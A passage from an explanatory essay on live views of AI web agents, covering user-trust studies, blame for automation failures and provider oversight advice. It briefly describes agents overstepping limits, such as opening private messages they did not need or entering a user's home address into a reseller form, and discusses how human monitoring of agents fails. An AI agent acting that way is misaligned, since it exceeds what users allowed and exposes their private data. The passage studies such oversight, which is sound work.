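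The 2026 study *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* comes closer to a live view. Its 16 participants used two versions of a spreadsheet agent. One paused at each step, explained it and let the user edit it. The other made all its changes and then summarized them. Participants said they trusted the step-by-step version more, but they completed about the same share of the work with each, 53 and 50 percent. They found 2.12 problems per session with the step-by-step version and 1.75 with the other, a small difference for so few people.

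One participant trusted the step-by-step version enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking it. If a live view has the same effect, it could reduce the checking it is meant to support. But the step-by-step version also added pauses, explanations and editing, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the work.

### More trust or better-placed trust?

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* trusted an AI tool but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to". More trust helps the user only if it leads them to accept good work without accepting more bad work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who trusted an agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their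 work was no better.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately. They gave people eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and paid 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of five groups of 25 people saw different supporting material.

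| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In these figures, people who saw a trace accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. That is more favorable to traces than the conclusion Palod and colleagues draw, which is that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The arguments for and against were the most promising way to reduce acceptance of wrong answers, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

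People's opinions of the material were a poor guide to its value. They found the one-sided argument helpful more often than any other material, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. Similarly, the redesigned trace in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. So although trust ratings showed the clearest differences in the experiment with four oversight strategies, they can't establish which strategy makes people better judges of an agent.

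### Measuring the effect of a live view

A study of live views would need to measure how often people accept good runs and how often they accept bad ones, both with and without the view. Suppose people accept 80 percent of good runs and 60 percent of bad ones without the view, and 90 percent and 80 percent with it. In this invented example, the view raises trust but makes people worse at telling good runs from bad.

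A single accuracy score could hide this. If 950 of 1,000 runs are good, people would judge 780 runs correctly without the view and 865 with it, because they would accept more of the good ones. But they would also accept 40 of the 50 bad runs instead of 30. Researchers should report good and bad runs separately and include enough bad runs to measure how often people accept them.

A third group could watch an animation of web pages that contains no information about the run. If the animation raised acceptance as much as the real view did, the appearance of effort would probably be the cause. Researchers should also test whether people check the agent's next task less carefully after watching it succeed, since trust from one run may carry over to another.

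### The nearest person gets the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

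One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the indirect reading was wrong. Early news reports still focused on human error.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how a system's rules can shift blame onto its human operators. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots failed to recover from the stall that followed. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by that standard, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. A provider could similarly reason that an agent's live view and stop button were both working, so the mistake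 must be the user's.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. People blamed the manufacturer, partly because the operators had no way to see the fault. A user who sees only an agent's finished result can likewise say that they couldn't have known about an error along the way. The case suggests that a live view weakens that defense, even if it gives the user no real chance to act.

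### The user who could have watched

Suppose an agent types the user's home address into a ticket reseller's form while the user is answering email. Whether the user is to blame depends not only on whether they could have watched, but also on whether they had time to stop the agent. If the agent submits the form too quickly for anyone to stop it, Elish's argument clearly applies to blaming the user for looking away. The argument is weaker if the address stays on the screen for half a minute, because the user then had a chance to step in.

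Blame also depends on the user's role. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was looking down. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, but the driver, not Uber, faced possible criminal charges. Unlike that driver, a person using an agent to order groceries has not been hired to watch it.

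On the other hand, the user has some control that the safety driver lacked. They choose the task, the accounts the agent can reach and often how frequently it asks for approval. Someone who gives an agent access to their email and turns off all approvals has time to think about that decision, so it is fairer to hold them responsible for it than for failing to notice one click.

Elish interprets a few famous accidents, mostly through American news coverage, and doesn't settle who is legally liable. Most mistakes by agents will never reach the news, but users may still blame themselves. Elish warns that people who think they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A customer who thinks "I should have been watching" may never ask for a refund or report the error.

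Seeing a problem you can't act on is unpleasant as well as unhelpful. In *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy controls for web agents, people felt anxious and helpless when they saw notices about an agent's use of private data but had no way to intervene.

### What providers ask of users

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent told users to "stop tasks immediately if something seems suspicious". The company's current cloud browser guide tells them to stop the task if ChatGPT "opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information". A user who leaves a task running in the background, as the product allows, can't follow that advice until they come back. Google's and Anthropic's advice to supervise sensitive tasks has the same problem.

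Neither of OpenAI's two help pages covers who pays for an agent's mistake. The company can cite their advice when a user complains, but the advice doesn't settle who is liable. Confirmations may expose users to more blame than a live view does, because the user's "yes" stays in the conversation even if the confirmation request didn't make the consequences clear.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts the duty on providers instead. They must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The article applies only to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, so it wouldn't normally cover an agent that orders groceries. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

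### What watching can teach

A live view can help users decide what to delegate in future, even if it prevents no errors in the current task. Someone who watches a few grocery orders may notice that the agent always picks the first product in the list, and start naming brands in the request. They may also find that it searches well but struggles with delivery slots, and book those themselves. Participants in the spreadsheet study explained the agent's work more fully when they had followed its steps, which suggests that users can learn this way.

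Watching also gives the user evidence about whether the agent respects limits. Pochampally and colleagues point out that an agent can produce good output and still take actions it shouldn't. For example, a live view might show the agent opening private messages it didn't need, which the user couldn't learn from a correct answer alone. A user who sees this can stop the task early without knowing exactly what is wrong, as people supervising Operator did in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*.

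Watching teaches users much more about an agent's habits than about its rare errors. If an agent makes a serious error in one of every 200 tasks, as in the earlier estimate, a user who watches 20 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. The user will have learned how the agent shops, but could wrongly conclude that it can safely send email unsupervised. The provider may also replace the model, and the agent's habits may then change.
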